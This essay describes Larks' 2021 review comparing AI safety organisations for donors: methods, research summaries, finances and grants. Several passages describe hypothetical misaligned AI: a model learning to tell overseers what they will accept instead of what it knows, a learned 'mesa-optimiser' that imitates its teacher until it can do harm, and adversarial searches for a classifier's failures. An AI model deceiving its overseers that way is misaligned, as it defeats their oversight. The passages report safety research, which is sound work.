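# Larks' 2021 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison

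## What the review was and how it judged organisations

The *2021 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* is a long online post that compares organisations working on AI safety to help people decide where to donate. Larks, its pseudonymous author, summarised a year of research from more than twenty organisations, compared it with their spending, and ended with a personal donation. Much of the research concerned AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Larks cares about alignment because of existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

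Larks posted the review on 23 December 2021 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most cost-effective ways of doing good. A copy appeared on the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss technical work. The review was the sixth in a yearly series that began in 2016, and it covered work from 1 December 2020 to 30 November 2021. Each edition includes the previous December because a review published before Christmas misses most of that month's papers. The reading time listed on the EA Forum is 73 minutes, and Larks advised against reading the review from start to finish.

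Little about Larks is public beyond a background in institutional investment, which shows in how Larks describes the task. Larks compares it to the work of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that estimates how much good global health charities do with donors' money, and to that of a securities analyst, who studies companies from outside and tells investors which shares look worth buying. In 2016 Larks found nobody doing either job for AI safety. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the foundation that was the field's largest funder in 2021, had assessed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group known for mathematical work, but had not compared it with any alternative.

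Both comparisons fail on measurement. GiveWell can count years of life and an analyst can count profits, but Larks conceded in the first edition that nobody can measure how much a paper lowers the risk from AI. The series therefore relies on Larks' own judgement throughout.

### From papers to a donation

For each organisation, Larks began by gathering the year's papers and more substantial blog posts. Larks then wrote a paragraph on each of the ones that seemed most relevant, explaining the main idea, giving an opinion and ending with one of 21 informal tags, such as #Interpretability or #Policy, so that readers could search by topic. When researchers from several organisations wrote a paper together, as they often did, Larks summarised it under the first author's organisation and only listed it under the others.

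Larks covered only a sample of the big academic groups' work. Larks warned that this undersold the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley group with a very large output, because an organisation that wrote a single report would get full coverage. Larks generally did not check proofs and trusted researchers to report their simulations honestly.

Larks then compared each organisation's output with its budget, for a rough sense of average cost-effectiveness, and its reserves with the next year's budget, for a rough sense of how urgently it needed funding. Larks did not use a formula to combine the two. Donors need to know what the next dollar would do, which an average doesn't show, since a productive organisation with large reserves may have no use for more money. Larks treated the average as a starting point and adjusted from there.

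Larks emailed organisations a few questions to fill gaps in the public record, asking whether anyone significant had joined or left and, for the first time in 2021, which other organisation they would most like to see funded. Representatives of 22 organisations and funders then saw drafts of their own entries, up from 13 in 2020.

That courtesy may have reduced errors, but a mild entry does not prove that Larks approved. Larks believed that the field produced a lot of weak work, including many papers that amount to "just use ML to learn ethics", and that peer review did little to stop it. Larks also doubted the usual practice of ignoring such papers, because newcomers cannot tell which ones the experts are ignoring, but mostly followed it out of a dislike of conflict and of acting alone. If a paper is missing from the review, Larks may have thought it poor or may have missed it.

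Larks wanted readers to reach their own conclusions first, so the donation decision comes at the end, in a cipher that keeps them from reading it by accident. The cipher, ROT13, shifts each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, and anyone can decode it in seconds with a free tool.

### Why past results and public information

According to Larks, many funders look for a very clever person who understands the problem and back that person. Larks saw merit in this but trusted it less than they did, because it favours people who talk well and people the funder already knows. Small donors also find it hard to fund individual researchers. In the 2016 edition, Larks also argued that if donors simply follow good researchers from place to place, nobody holds the institutions accountable for their record.

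Larks preferred public information for similar reasons. Larks thought inside information always makes one's friends look good, whereas readers can check a published paper. But relying on public information meant missing a good deal that matters, because much of the field's discussion took place in private documents that Larks could not see, and some organisations kept research secret.

The review's focus on papers also meant it gave less attention to other kinds of achievement. Larks argued that papers are easier to measure than outreach, and that progress has to come from persuading AI researchers, which good technical work does best. The first reason is one of convenience, and it most disadvantages groups that mainly develop people, such as AI Safety Support, which coached early-career researchers and had no research of its own for Larks to review.

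Larks admitted that judging organisations by their track record disadvantages young ones most, because almost all their value lies in the future, but thought this was the right approach for donors without close contacts. Larks compared it to the way companies raise money, where people who know the founders invest first and the wider public buys shares once there are results to inspect. In 2016, Larks had also argued that many new groups started with enough money for a few years' work, after which donors could judge them properly. If that money wasn't enough to build a track record, a little more was unlikely to help.

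The argument holds if informed early funders exist and choose well, but it is weaker if they have the biases Larks describes, because the groups they overlook may never build a track record. Larks answered that insiders too should give more weight to past results, but this doesn't help a group that has none. The 2016 edition also allowed an exception where funding has a threshold, such as when $6 million would attract a critical mass of talent but $5.9 million would not.

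Larks had a mild preference, unrelated to output, for projects outside Berkeley and San Francisco. Larks thought the field was too concentrated there, and the review describes the area as expensive and dysfunctional. A commenter objected that evidence was now available, since one could pair Californian organisations with British ones in the same line of research and compare their work. Larks doubted that such a small, messy sample would be very informative, and replied that location hardly matters once one has read an organisation's papers. By that reasoning, the preference should count mainly for groups without a track record, about which Larks had the least other evidence.

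### How Larks expected progress to happen

The preference for technical papers rests on a simple theory, which Larks calls the research flywheel. Researchers identify interesting problems, which attract newcomers, some motivated by altruism and others by the puzzles themselves. Researchers then solve some of the problems, and the solutions bring credibility and prestige, which attract more people, and the cycle repeats. In this theory, a growing share of AI researchers come to care about safety, and they adopt safer techniques voluntarily, under pressure from staff, managers and specialist investors, without the involvement of politicians or voters. Larks names China as a weak spot in the theory.

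Larks valued technical results above essays on strategy, while admitting that the essays are much easier for a non-expert to judge. Larks gave less credit to safety research that also made AI more capable, or that companies would have produced anyway, such as work on self-driving car safety.

Alex Flint's *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* praised the clarity of this theory, which the 2020 edition had set out in the same terms, but called it "completely wrong". Flint argued that growth by default makes deep work harder, just as extra employees make it harder for anyone in a company to get important things done, because most people cannot ignore the noise around them. A commenter thought the analogy was exaggerated, citing someone at MIRI who barely read other people's work, and blamed the pressure to publish instead. Flint then narrowed the claim, saying that it is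 good to help people who already want to work on safety, but dangerous to use prestige to attract people who do not care much about the problem, and to tempt those who do care into chasing prestige too.

In that form, the objection is hard to dismiss, though it rests on analogy and experience rather than data. Larks' own complaint about weak papers supports it, because Larks blamed them partly on the respect and funding that had attracted so many new researchers. Larks argues least for the flywheel's last step. A researcher may care about safety and still work for a company that loses money by waiting, and Larks gives no example of staff or investors getting such a company to wait.

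### Policy and near-term harms

Larks concluded that policy outreach to the general public probably does more harm than good, because it may antagonise the researchers who need to be persuaded. Larks argued that governments consult outside experts on technical policy, so no useful rule will pass until leading AI researchers agree that one is needed. Campaigning for rules before then makes agreement less likely. Researchers may take the campaigners for technophobes, like the opponents of genetically modified food, and the subject may split into hostile camps as climate change did. People who come to see safety law as a nuisance will then be harder to persuade to take extra care voluntarily. Nuclear power was the only case Larks could think of in which scientists were fairly happy with punitive safety rules. Many of the people who first raised the alarm about it were scientists, and the rules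 still all but ended progress in the industry.

Larks had stated the opposing case in 2016, before rejecting it. The danger from AI is what economists call a negative externality, because a developer collects the gains from moving fast while everyone shares the risk. Economists usually propose taxes and legal liability as remedies, and where the damage cannot be reversed there is an argument for outright regulation. This matters for the flywheel because voluntary restraint falls short when there is an externality. Larks' reply, which concerned tactics, gives a reason to win over the experts first but does not show that their goodwill would be enough.

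The 2021 review did praise some policy work, calling a set of proposals to the British government on extreme risks more realistic than many earlier policy papers. It also considered the European Union's draft AI law, whose institutions might in theory be used later to regulate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Larks doubted this would happen in practice, because the EU often leaves flawed regulations unchanged. The draft would not cover much of the work at DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, for three separate reasons: Britain had left the EU, many of the systems were not yet on the market, and the law was not aimed at AGI. Flint similarly thought that talking to policymakers helps but that broad public outreach probably does harm.

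Larks later became much more supportive of regulation. In January 2025 Larks published *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, a plan for a regulator with power over the largest training runs. Companies would register their plans in advance. Each January the regulator would raise the cap on the size of a run, and it would test every model submitted by 30 June on equal terms, so that nobody gained by finishing sooner. Models that passed could go on sale at the end of December, and if none passed, the next rise in the cap would be delayed. The plan kept some of Larks' earlier caution. The regulator would have little say over how an approved model was used, and in the comments Larks trusted officials to limit computing power and run tests agreed in advance, but not to recognise a dangerous new algorithm. Still, Larks offered the plan partly to give people something to campaign for,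 whereas in 2021 Larks had thought that such campaigning would backfire.

Larks was also sceptical in 2021 of work on AI's current and near-term harms. Larks thought self-driving cars threatened only local tragedies, which their makers had good reason to prevent. Fears of unemployment seemed exaggerated to Larks for any AI short of AGI. Larks considered disputes over algorithmic bias essentially political, but granted that they had some link to the problem of teaching machines human values.

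Defenders of near-term work say it can introduce people to the larger risks. The 2021 edition added a stronger argument, that near-term concerns could produce governance institutions that would later prove useful. Larks answered that recruiting people this way seems somewhat disingenuous, attracts opportunists and puts off anyone who finds the near-term worries unconvincing. Larks also argued that the resulting laws can do damage, and blamed privacy rules in Europe and America for making the pandemic harder to track. These replies deal with near-term work as a means of reducing existential risk. They do not address the simpler defence that harm to people today is worth preventing for its own sake, which the review could not score because it judged work by a single standard.

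### Conflicts of interest

In the 2016 edition, Larks called the conflict-of-interest disclosures in Open Philanthropy's assessment of MIRI painful to read, because Larks thought analysts should not share a house with the people they assess. Larks' own disclosures in 2020 listed a summer fellowship at MIRI, which then had a different name, brief volunteering for the EA group Giving What We Can, and contract work that Larks' wife had done for Open Philanthropy. Larks had no other financial ties except as a donor, and no romantic ties with anyone who had worked at the other organisations.

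In the 2021 statement, by contrast, Larks said that he had acquired many conflicts of interest during the year and could not disclose them all individually because of "another ethical constraint", which the review does not explain. Readers should therefore assume a possible conflict with every organisation in the review.

A commenter replied that a warning covering everything was uninformative, and suggested that Larks sort the organisations into those with no conflict, a mild one, and a moderate or strong one, which would help donors without revealing the details. Larks agreed that this would be much more useful and had written something close to it in an earlier draft, but the nature of the constraint made it difficult to reveal even that a conflict existed with any particular group.

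Readers had no way to adjust for possible bias in a favourable entry. Larks had argued that relying on public information guarded against favouring friends, and to a degree it still does, since anyone can compare a paper with its summary. But outsiders cannot check Larks's choice of papers to feature or how Larks weighed one organisation against another. Larks seems to have accepted this limit, since the enciphered passage begins by repeating the warning about conflicts of interest and asks readers not to treat the donation as a recommendation.

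## What the published research showed

Larks called five works from 2021 excellent. They came from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, MIRI, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. None came from CHAI or from three organisations new to the field, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Redwood Research and Anthropic. This is weaker evidence about those groups than it may seem, because the share of their work that Larks saw varied widely.

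### Five organisations' output

CHAI produced a very large amount of work, and Larks summarised twelve pieces that seemed interesting. *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, models a person who cares about many things and a machine whose goal includes only some of them. Because resources are scarce, the machine takes them from whatever its goal leaves out. Larks pointed out that some of the proposed remedies work only if someone knows what the goal omits.

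Another CHAI paper, by Daniel Filan and colleagues, looked for clusters in neural networks, groups of artificial neurons with strong connections to each other and weak ones to the rest of the network. Trained networks had more clusters than random ones, which suggests that a network may have parts that people could study separately. Thomas and Eli (2022), in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, also picked out this paper, though they knew little about the academic work either.

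Larks criticized a CHAI essay by Andrew Critch, which described how competition could force companies to sacrifice human interests until humanity dies out, even if their AI systems are well-behaved. Larks objected that fierce competition normally benefits customers, and that companies with thin margins can't afford to fortify themselves against the public. In the best version of the argument Larks could construct, the companies exploit insecure property rights, and the remedy would resemble a carbon tax. But this version brings back the externality argument for regulation, which Larks had rejected in 2016.

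MIRI published little because its policy was to keep research private by default. In December 2020 it announced that the research directions it had begun in 2017 had been disappointing and that it was winding them down. Most of its engineers left. Larks had never given the secret programme much credit, so the news hardly changed Larks' opinion of MIRI.

Larks found four public pieces from MIRI to summarise. One was a mathematical paper that Larks praised highly. Another was a conversation in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, wished for a secret team of five good researchers to try out ideas that would probably fail, and Larks asked whether MIRI was already such a team.

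ARC's output was mostly posts by Paul Christiano, who founded it in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. He described a problem with training language models, programs such as OpenAI's GPT-3 that learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. If developers train such a model to answer questions and reward the answers that people accept, the model might learn to report what it has worked out or to predict what a person would say. Both habits earn the same reward whenever the person is right, so the reward doesn't show which one the model has learned.

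Christiano suggested several ways to make training favour honest answers, including training in stages and using a small set of exceptionally reliable answers. Larks admitted not understanding one of the steps. By 2022 ARC was working on a general form of the problem, in which one model, the predictor, forecasts what will happen, and another, the reporter, must tell people what the predictor believes. Thomas and Eli thought this was one of the most promising approaches to alignment, but were unsure whether a solution exists even in theory.

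The review includes no research under the name of Anthropic, a company founded by former members of OpenAI's safety team. Larks said Anthropic's first publication came out one day too late and would go into the next edition, which never appeared. That description fits a December 2021 paper by Askell, Bai and colleagues, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, which tested simple ways of making a language model helpful, honest and harmless.

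Askell and colleagues showed the model 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before each exchange. This improved behaviour, especially in larger models. It made small models worse at other tasks but had almost no such effect on large ones. Askell and colleagues also compared training a model to copy good answers with training it to learn which of two answers is better. Learning from comparisons worked much better for tasks with degrees of quality, such as summarising, but made little difference where an answer simply passes or fails.

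Thomas and Eli doubted that making current models behave better helps with the core problems of aligning AGI. Askell and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They shared the concern that very capable systems would be different, but argued that researchers should first get a baseline working, because if they kept failing they would at least learn where the hard parts are.

### Redwood's first project

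Redwood, a Berkeley group that began public alignment research in 2021, had a project under way but no results yet. *Redwood Research's current project* (Shlegeris, 2021) outlined a plan to stop a language model from ever describing an injury when it continues a story, without making its writing worse. Violence stood in for any behaviour, such as deceit, that developers want to rule out but can't define with a formula.

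Redwood first had to train a classifier, a separate model that recognises continuations in which someone gets hurt. Filtering out those continuations would leave a system that was safe but clumsy. Redwood then planned to train a single model to imitate the filtered system, so that other developers could easily adopt the method. Redwood could accept many false alarms from the classifier, because rejecting a harmless sentence does little harm, but wanted it to miss injuries far less often than is normal in machine learning.

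It was unclear what counted as a miss. In one example, the model did not understand that anything bad had happened to a character called Fil, though the largest version of GPT-3 did. Shlegeris did not consider this an egregious failure, because the model had not understood the story. The distinction matters for alignment, where the greater worry is a system that understands the harm and causes it anyway.

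Larks wrote that Redwood was restraining GPT-3. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, Redwood used a different language model, GPT-Neo, and 4,300 pieces of fan fiction about a teenage spy. The work took a dozen researchers.

Redwood published its results in a 2022 paper, which Daniel Ziegler of Redwood discussed with Filan (2022) in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. Contractors searched for injuries that the classifier missed, and Redwood trained it on what they found. This raised the time a contractor needed to find another missed injury from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Redwood could also make the classifier very strict without much harm to the writing. But it had hoped for a system that never failed, and a contractor could still find a failure in under an hour.

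Larks could not have known any of this in December 2021. Larks based the Redwood entry on a plan and on an impression that the team members Larks knew were talented. Elsewhere, Larks advised donors to distrust that kind of inside evidence.

### Two mathematical papers

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) is about a machine that learns by copying a teacher. Earlier theory assumed that the learner could start over after a mistake, but this paper does not. The learner keeps a list of plausible models of the teacher and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities often add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the learner asks the teacher to choose.

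Suppose the list has two models and the learner can turn left or right. One model gives left a probability of 0.7 and right 0.3, while the other gives left 0.4 and right 0.6. The learner turns left with probability 0.4, turns right with probability 0.3, and asks for help with the remaining 0.3, which would be zero if the models agreed.

If the list includes a correct model of the teacher, the learner is never more likely than the teacher to choose an action by itself, because the lowest probability can't exceed the correct one. An action the teacher would never take gets a probability of zero, however high a probability another model gives it. This guards against a mesa-optimiser, a learned program with its own goals, which might predict the teacher perfectly until it has a chance to do harm. Larks complained that a blog post about the work makes this purpose clear while the paper never uses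 the term, perhaps because of its reviewers.

Larks worried that the method might learn very slowly and that the correct model might not be on the list to begin with. The mathematics gives some reason for both worries. A number α sets how plausible a model must be to stay on the list, and w is the probability the learner initially assigns to the correct model. The probability that the correct model always stays on the list is at least 1 − α/w. A smaller α is therefore safer, but the proven limit on how much the learner asks for help grows in proportion to 1/α³.

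With two actions, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, the correct model stays on the list with at least 99% probability. The cubed probability of asking, summed over all time, is then limited to about 5 × 10¹⁹. The learner will eventually ask less and less often, but a limit that large doesn't restrict how often it asks in any realistic period.

In a simulation, the learner did far better than the limit suggests. It took over from a travel agent who recommends restaurants to fussy clients, choosing among about half a million models of the agent. It asked for help with about 490 of roughly 12,000 recommendations, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. But the correct model was among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic.

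Larks also overstated the main result, writing that the method keeps the probability of a catastrophe proportionate to the risk under the teacher. Cohen and colleagues proved only that, as an event becomes less likely under the teacher, the upper bound on its probability under the learner falls about as fast as a power of a logarithm. If a disaster became a million times less likely under the teacher, the bound might barely fall.

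MIRI's paper, *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021), is about how to tell from statistics which of two things came first. The best-known method, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, represents variables as points and causes as arrows between them, and requires someone to choose the variables beforehand. Garrabrant starts with only a set of possible outcomes and considers the different ways of dividing it up.

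The outcomes 0, 1, 2 and 3 can be divided into {0, 1} and {2, 3}, or into {0, 2} and {1, 3}. Any part of the first division shares exactly one outcome with any part of the second. For example, {0, 1} and {1, 3} share only 1. Garrabrant calls such a collection of divisions a factorisation, because it breaks up a set much as 2 × 2 breaks up the number 4. This set has four factorisations: three are pairs of two-way divisions, and the other is a single division that puts every outcome in its own part.

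To define time order, Garrabrant first defines a variable's history as the smallest set of factors that fixes its value. One variable comes before another if its history is contained in the other's and is smaller. The four outcomes can be written as the binary pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11. Let X be the first digit, Y the second, and V whether the two are equal. Suppose we learn that X is independent of V and that V is not constant.

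Independence here means that the histories of X and V have nothing in common. But Y and V together determine X, so everything in X's history must be in Y's history or V's. It can't be in V's, so it must be in Y's. By the same reasoning, V's history is also inside Y's. Y's history therefore contains all of X's and something more, so X came before Y. We would see this pattern if someone tossed a coin to get X, then tossed another to decide whether Y should copy X or reverse it.

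Larks thought that getting a direction of time without Pearl's arrows felt "a bit like cheating". The method does this partly by assuming that the independence is no accident. X is also independent of V when two fair coins are tossed separately, and in that case neither toss has to come first. The number of factorisations grows from four for a set of four outcomes to about 182 billion for a set of sixteen. Garrabrant did not know whether any procedure could always decide what order the data imply. The paper is a new foundation for reasoning about cause and time, but its use in alignment was still speculative.

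### Understanding models and getting more out of them

*Curve Circuits*, by Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, examined how a neural network recognises curves in pictures. They worked out what individual neurons do, described the network's method in English, and then more or less rebuilt that part of it from the description. This is a demanding test, because a rebuild based on a mistaken explanation probably wouldn't have worked. Larks had not expected anyone to explain a neural network so well, but asked whether pictures were unusually easy and whether the approach would work on language models.

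A researcher replied in the comments that their team had released its first paper on the question the day before. The team could not quite interpret individual neurons in a language model, but it could sometimes tell what role was played by an attention head, a component that carries information from one part of a text to another. Larks' doubt was reasonable, but language models could be partly interpreted.

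Thomas and Eli expected the difficulty to grow with the size of the model. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced some of the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, took to reach its answers. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is progress on a much larger and more general system, but it falls well short of rebuilding such a system from a description.

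In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy proposed a way to practise alignment on existing models. A model like GPT-3 may have learned a lot about medicine from its training text and still give poor medical advice, because it was trained to continue text rather than to help patients. Cotra wanted researchers to draw out the knowledge these models already contain without making them more powerful.

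One version, which Cotra calls sandwiching, uses a task on which experts do better than the model and laypeople do worse. The laypeople try to get expert-level work from the model without consulting experts, and the experts then judge the result. Everyone may one day be in the laypeople's position, working with a system that knows more than they do, but with no experts able to judge its work.

Larks saw Cotra's proposal as a possible dry run for the larger problem, and conceded that a one-sentence description makes it sound bad. Larks gave less credit to work that companies would do anyway, and companies also want useful models, so it is a slightly odd favourite. Part of Cotra's answer was that models giving good advice and forecasts would help people handle the arrival of more powerful ones. In 2022 Anthropic tried a simple form of the experiment and found that people who consulted an unreliable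 language model did better on hard questions than either the people or the model alone. The design depends on experts who can still outperform the model, so suitable tasks become scarcer as models improve.

### Cooperation and competition law

Larks' fifth favourite was *AI & Antitrust*, a legal paper by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield. To prevent a race in which everyone neglects safety, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with any other company that came close to building AGI and to help it instead. Hua and Belfield warned that keeping the promise could break Article 101(1) of the European Union's main treaty, which bans agreements between companies that restrict competition. The legal risk is greatest late in a race and between market leaders, which is also when the promise would matter most. OpenAI made the promise alone, which only partly reduces the risk.

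Hua and Belfield were optimistic overall. Larks was more pessimistic based on the same arguments, doubting that a company could convince a hostile regulator of collusion's speculative benefits. Larks also listed three responses the paper had not considered: staying out of Europe, relying on enforcement being too slow to matter, and lobbying for weaker antitrust law. One of the paper's authors replied that their next paper would examine slow enforcement, which might make the law irrelevant in some scenarios but not in others, and that another paper would argue against weakening the law.

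### What Larks' reading missed

The exchange shows Larks at their best, since a careful outsider can follow a legal argument and disagree with its conclusion. Mathematics is harder for an outsider to judge. Larks had not checked all the proofs, and their mistake about Cohen and colleagues' paper concerned the result that makes it important for safety. Larks' praise for the two mathematical papers is therefore better evidence that the papers address good questions than that their results are strong.

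One reader asked why neither the 2020 nor the 2021 edition mentioned infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to learn and make decisions when none of one's hypotheses describes the world exactly. Cohen and colleagues had left a similar problem unresolved. Larks replied that the search prioritised posts by named organisations, and that one of the theory's authors, who writes as Diffractor, listed no affiliation. No institution had put the work on its research page or mentioned it to Larks, and the posts did not rank high enough in the Alignment Forum's votes.

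On reflection, Larks accepted that the work seemed to be affiliated with MIRI. The reader pointed out that MIRI's own summary of 2020 had named it among the group's most interesting public work. Larks' filters were sensible, but they all relied on an institution or a crowd of readers to notice work first. That bias is tolerable in a review meant to guide donations to organisations, but more serious for donors who want to know where the best ideas are, especially if those ideas come from people working alone.

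Another reader could not see what Ought, a San Francisco group building an automated research assistant called Elicit, had to do with alignment. One of its founders explained that Elicit breaks questions into smaller steps that people can understand, and that this may be a safer way to train powerful systems than judging only the final result. Larks had described both Elicit and the group's earlier work on breaking up tasks, but had not connected them, so the review left out the reason for the research. Larks had complained about a similar omission, a missing word, in the paper on imitation.

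### Paying for research nobody can read

Careful reading doesn't help in judging secret research. Larks thought openness was clearly best for much safety work, but not for findings that would also help people build more powerful or dangerous systems. Funders who pay for work they can't see invite charlatans, and even honest researchers may slack off. But refusing to fund such work gives researchers a financial reason to publish things that should stay private. Larks also wondered whether it is wise to tell people that someone else is doing secret research.

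In practice, Larks gave secret work little credit. MIRI's announcement seems to support that, because donors who had taken the programme on trust would have paid for research that MIRI judged a disappointment. But ambitious research often fails, and the failure doesn't show that funding it was a mistake. Refusing to credit secret work also doesn't remove the incentive to publish.

That incentive matters because publishing can also do harm. Thomas and Eli wished that Anthropic would publish less of its research on how models work and how they improve with size, because they thought this research also helped companies build stronger systems. They suggested sharing some results privately with safety researchers instead. An organisation that took their advice might look less productive to a reviewer like Larks, because it would have less work to show.

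A funder could ask a trusted expert to read the work in confidence. That would expose some charlatans without releasing anything dangerous, but donors would have to rely on the expert's judgement and connections. Larks had turned to public papers to avoid that reliance.

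## What the finances, grant records and survey showed

A donor who has found good research still needs to know whether the people doing it could use more money. Larks estimated this with runway, the number of years an organisation can operate on its reserves. Larks calculated it by dividing cash and pledged funding by the next year's planned budget.

CHAI had about $11 million and planned to spend $1.75 million in 2022, a runway of roughly six years. The table shows runways for CHAI and five other organisations, calculated with the same formula. Among the five, BERI (the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative) supplies staff and services to university research groups, AI Impacts studies questions such as when advanced AI will arrive, and AI Safety Camp helps newcomers try technical research.

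| Organisation | Cash and pledges | Spent in 2021 | Planned for 2022 | Runway (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | $11m | $1.25m | $1.75m | about 6 |
| MIRI | $30m | about $7.5m | $6m | about 5 |
| Ought | $3.8m | $1.4m | $2m | 1.9 |
| AI Safety Camp | $236,000 | $30,000 | $153,000 | 1.5 |
| BERI | $2.4m | $2.3m | $2m | 1.2 |
| AI Impacts | $340,000 | $240,000 | $650,000 | 0.5 |

Charities like to hold reserves because starting and closing a charity is expensive, and one bad year of donations could force a good one to close. Larks accepted this, but thought donors had reasons to want smaller reserves. Money in the bank could be used to do good now, and future donors can pay for future work. A charity with a lot of money also has less need to convince anyone of its value, so it can more easily stray from useful work.

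Larks therefore gave less weight to funding requests from charities that wanted much more than about 18 months of runway. A charity with a year's reserves in December adds that month's donations to them, which gives it a margin of safety until it asks again the following year.

By that standard, CHAI and MIRI had little need for small donors. A year earlier, CHAI had only 1.8 years of runway and MIRI had 2.1. MIRI then received some large cryptocurrency donations, and in January 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $11,955,246 to CHAI, spread over five years at about $2.4 million a year to let CHAI expand. Larks estimated CHAI's runway at close to five years if it grew.

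The formula also depends on how ambitious an organisation's plans are. At its 2021 rate of spending, AI Safety Camp could have lasted eight years, but it planned to spend five times as much. AI Impacts could have lasted 1.4 years, but it had shrunk to one or two people and wanted to hire again. Both could have grown more slowly if donations fell short. A short runway may therefore mean that an organisation will soon close, or only that it wants to grow, in which case donors need to decide whether the growth is worth paying for. Larks called the figures only suggestive.

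### Where the formula fails

Runway is a less meaningful measure for university groups. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), an Oxford group of philosophers and economists, told Larks that runway meant little in its case because it has to fund each employee fully for several years. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge could say only that its grants would end between early 2022 and mid-2024. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) could not share any figures because Oxford had banned it from fundraising, for reasons Larks did not know.

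Rethink Priorities, a research consultancy that works on many EA causes, had about $5.5 million, but donors had earmarked only about $400,000 of it for work on the long-term future. It planned to spend $1.5 million to $4 million on that work in 2022, so the earmarked money would cover one to three months.

The three new organisations did not want donations from the public. ARC was hiring but not raising funds. Redwood had plenty of money and had recently suggested that more would not increase its output much. Anthropic was a well-funded company, and Larks did not expect it to need or want donations. Larks gave no budget for any of the three, so readers could not compare their spending with their output.

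Even when an organisation's budget is known, it is hard to compare its spending with its output. MIRI spent about $1.9 million for each of the four public pieces Larks summarised, and CHAI spent about $100,000 for each of its twelve, but most of MIRI's research was private and Larks had covered only a sample of CHAI's. Salaries also complicate the comparison, because a charity that underpays its staff looks cheaper than it is. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, increased its spending from $500,000 in 2020 to $1.3 million in 2021, partly because it had decided to pay salaries only about 30% below the market rate. Larks tended to support the decision, on the grounds that paying people much less is like making them donate to their employer.

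### What the funders paid for

Donors who find all this too difficult can let a fund's managers choose for them, though they then have to judge the managers. Larks reviewed a year of grants from three funders and estimated how much of the money went to AI. For two of the funders, Larks also estimated how much went to grants that Larks would have made. Doubtful cases got partial credit. These are one person's estimates, and the second figure measures agreement with Larks, not how much good the grants did.

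The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pools donations and makes mostly small grants, many to individual AI safety researchers. Larks calculated that it granted about $4.96 million in 2021, with 66% going to AI-related work and 85% to grants Larks would have made. Larks saw no grants that seemed significantly harmful. Larks was keenest on grants for individual research, events and online platforms, and more sceptical of paying people to improve their skills. Larks regarded grants to large organisations as a mild tax on the fund's donors, who could have given to those organisations themselves.

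The LTFF's own reports broadly support the total. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* lists grants worth $1,650,795. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues) adds $982,469, and *Long-Term Future Fund December 2021 grant recommendations* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues) adds $2,081,577 for the rest of the year. These add up to about $4.71 million, 5% less than Larks' figure.

Two grants on Larks' list differ more from the account by Bergal and colleagues. The largest grant on the list was $572,000 for a forecasting tournament on existential risk, organised by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and two colleagues. Bergal and colleagues later reduced the LTFF's share to $200,000 because another donor covered the rest. Larks also listed a $250,000 grant as funding for a PhD, but Bergal and colleagues describe it as four years of fees and living costs for an undergraduate who hoped to reduce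 biological risks. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, worried that paying for undergraduate degrees would attract people who only pretended to care about the cause.

Open Philanthropy spent far more. Larks estimated that it made about $68.5 million in AI grants over twelve months, or 21% of everything it gave. Of this, $12 million went to CHAI and $47 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank that advises the American government. Larks described CSET as mainly focused on near-term AI issues, so over two-thirds of the money went to a group that mainly did a kind of work Larks generally doubted. This one grant also accounted for most of the increase from 2020, when Larks had estimated Open Philanthropy's AI grants at $19 million. Without it, the new total was about $21.5 million.

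Larks also checked Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship, which pays for PhDs, by reading the abstracts listed on the fellows' websites. More than half of the fellows chosen in 2018 and 2019 had published nothing relevant to AI safety since 2019, and only two had helped write a paper that Larks considered highly relevant. Open Philanthropy replied that the fellowship was not meant to be specific to safety and was partly meant to build a community, but Larks saw little sign that the fellows worked together. The check was crude because abstracts can miss relevant work and research takes time. Larks had allowed for the delay in 2020 by looking only at the first class, and told a fellow from a later class that having no papers so soon would not be strong evidence.

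The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mostly distributes money from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. Larks counted about $19.4 million in grants in 2021, including about $13.8 million for AI, and would have funded 75% of the total, a smaller share than for the LTFF. The fund explains in *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) that its process tends to favour projects that at least one of its advisers is excited about, even if the others are not. Disagreement is more likely with a fund that works this way, because it will back more projects that any given outsider would reject.

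The three totals overlap, because the SFF's largest gift of the year was $2.1 million to the LTFF. Bergal chaired the LTFF while working at Open Philanthropy. Larks noted that Open Philanthropy's size made it hard to evaluate independently, since almost everyone able to do so had received its money or might want to.

### The survey of second preferences

Larks added a question asking organisations which of the others they would most like to see funded. This was a quick way to draw on the many things researchers know about each other's plans and abilities but never publish. The LTFF was by far the most common answer, followed distantly by the general suggestion to fund something that seemed underfunded. Larks considered the size of the lead a significant point in the LTFF's favour.

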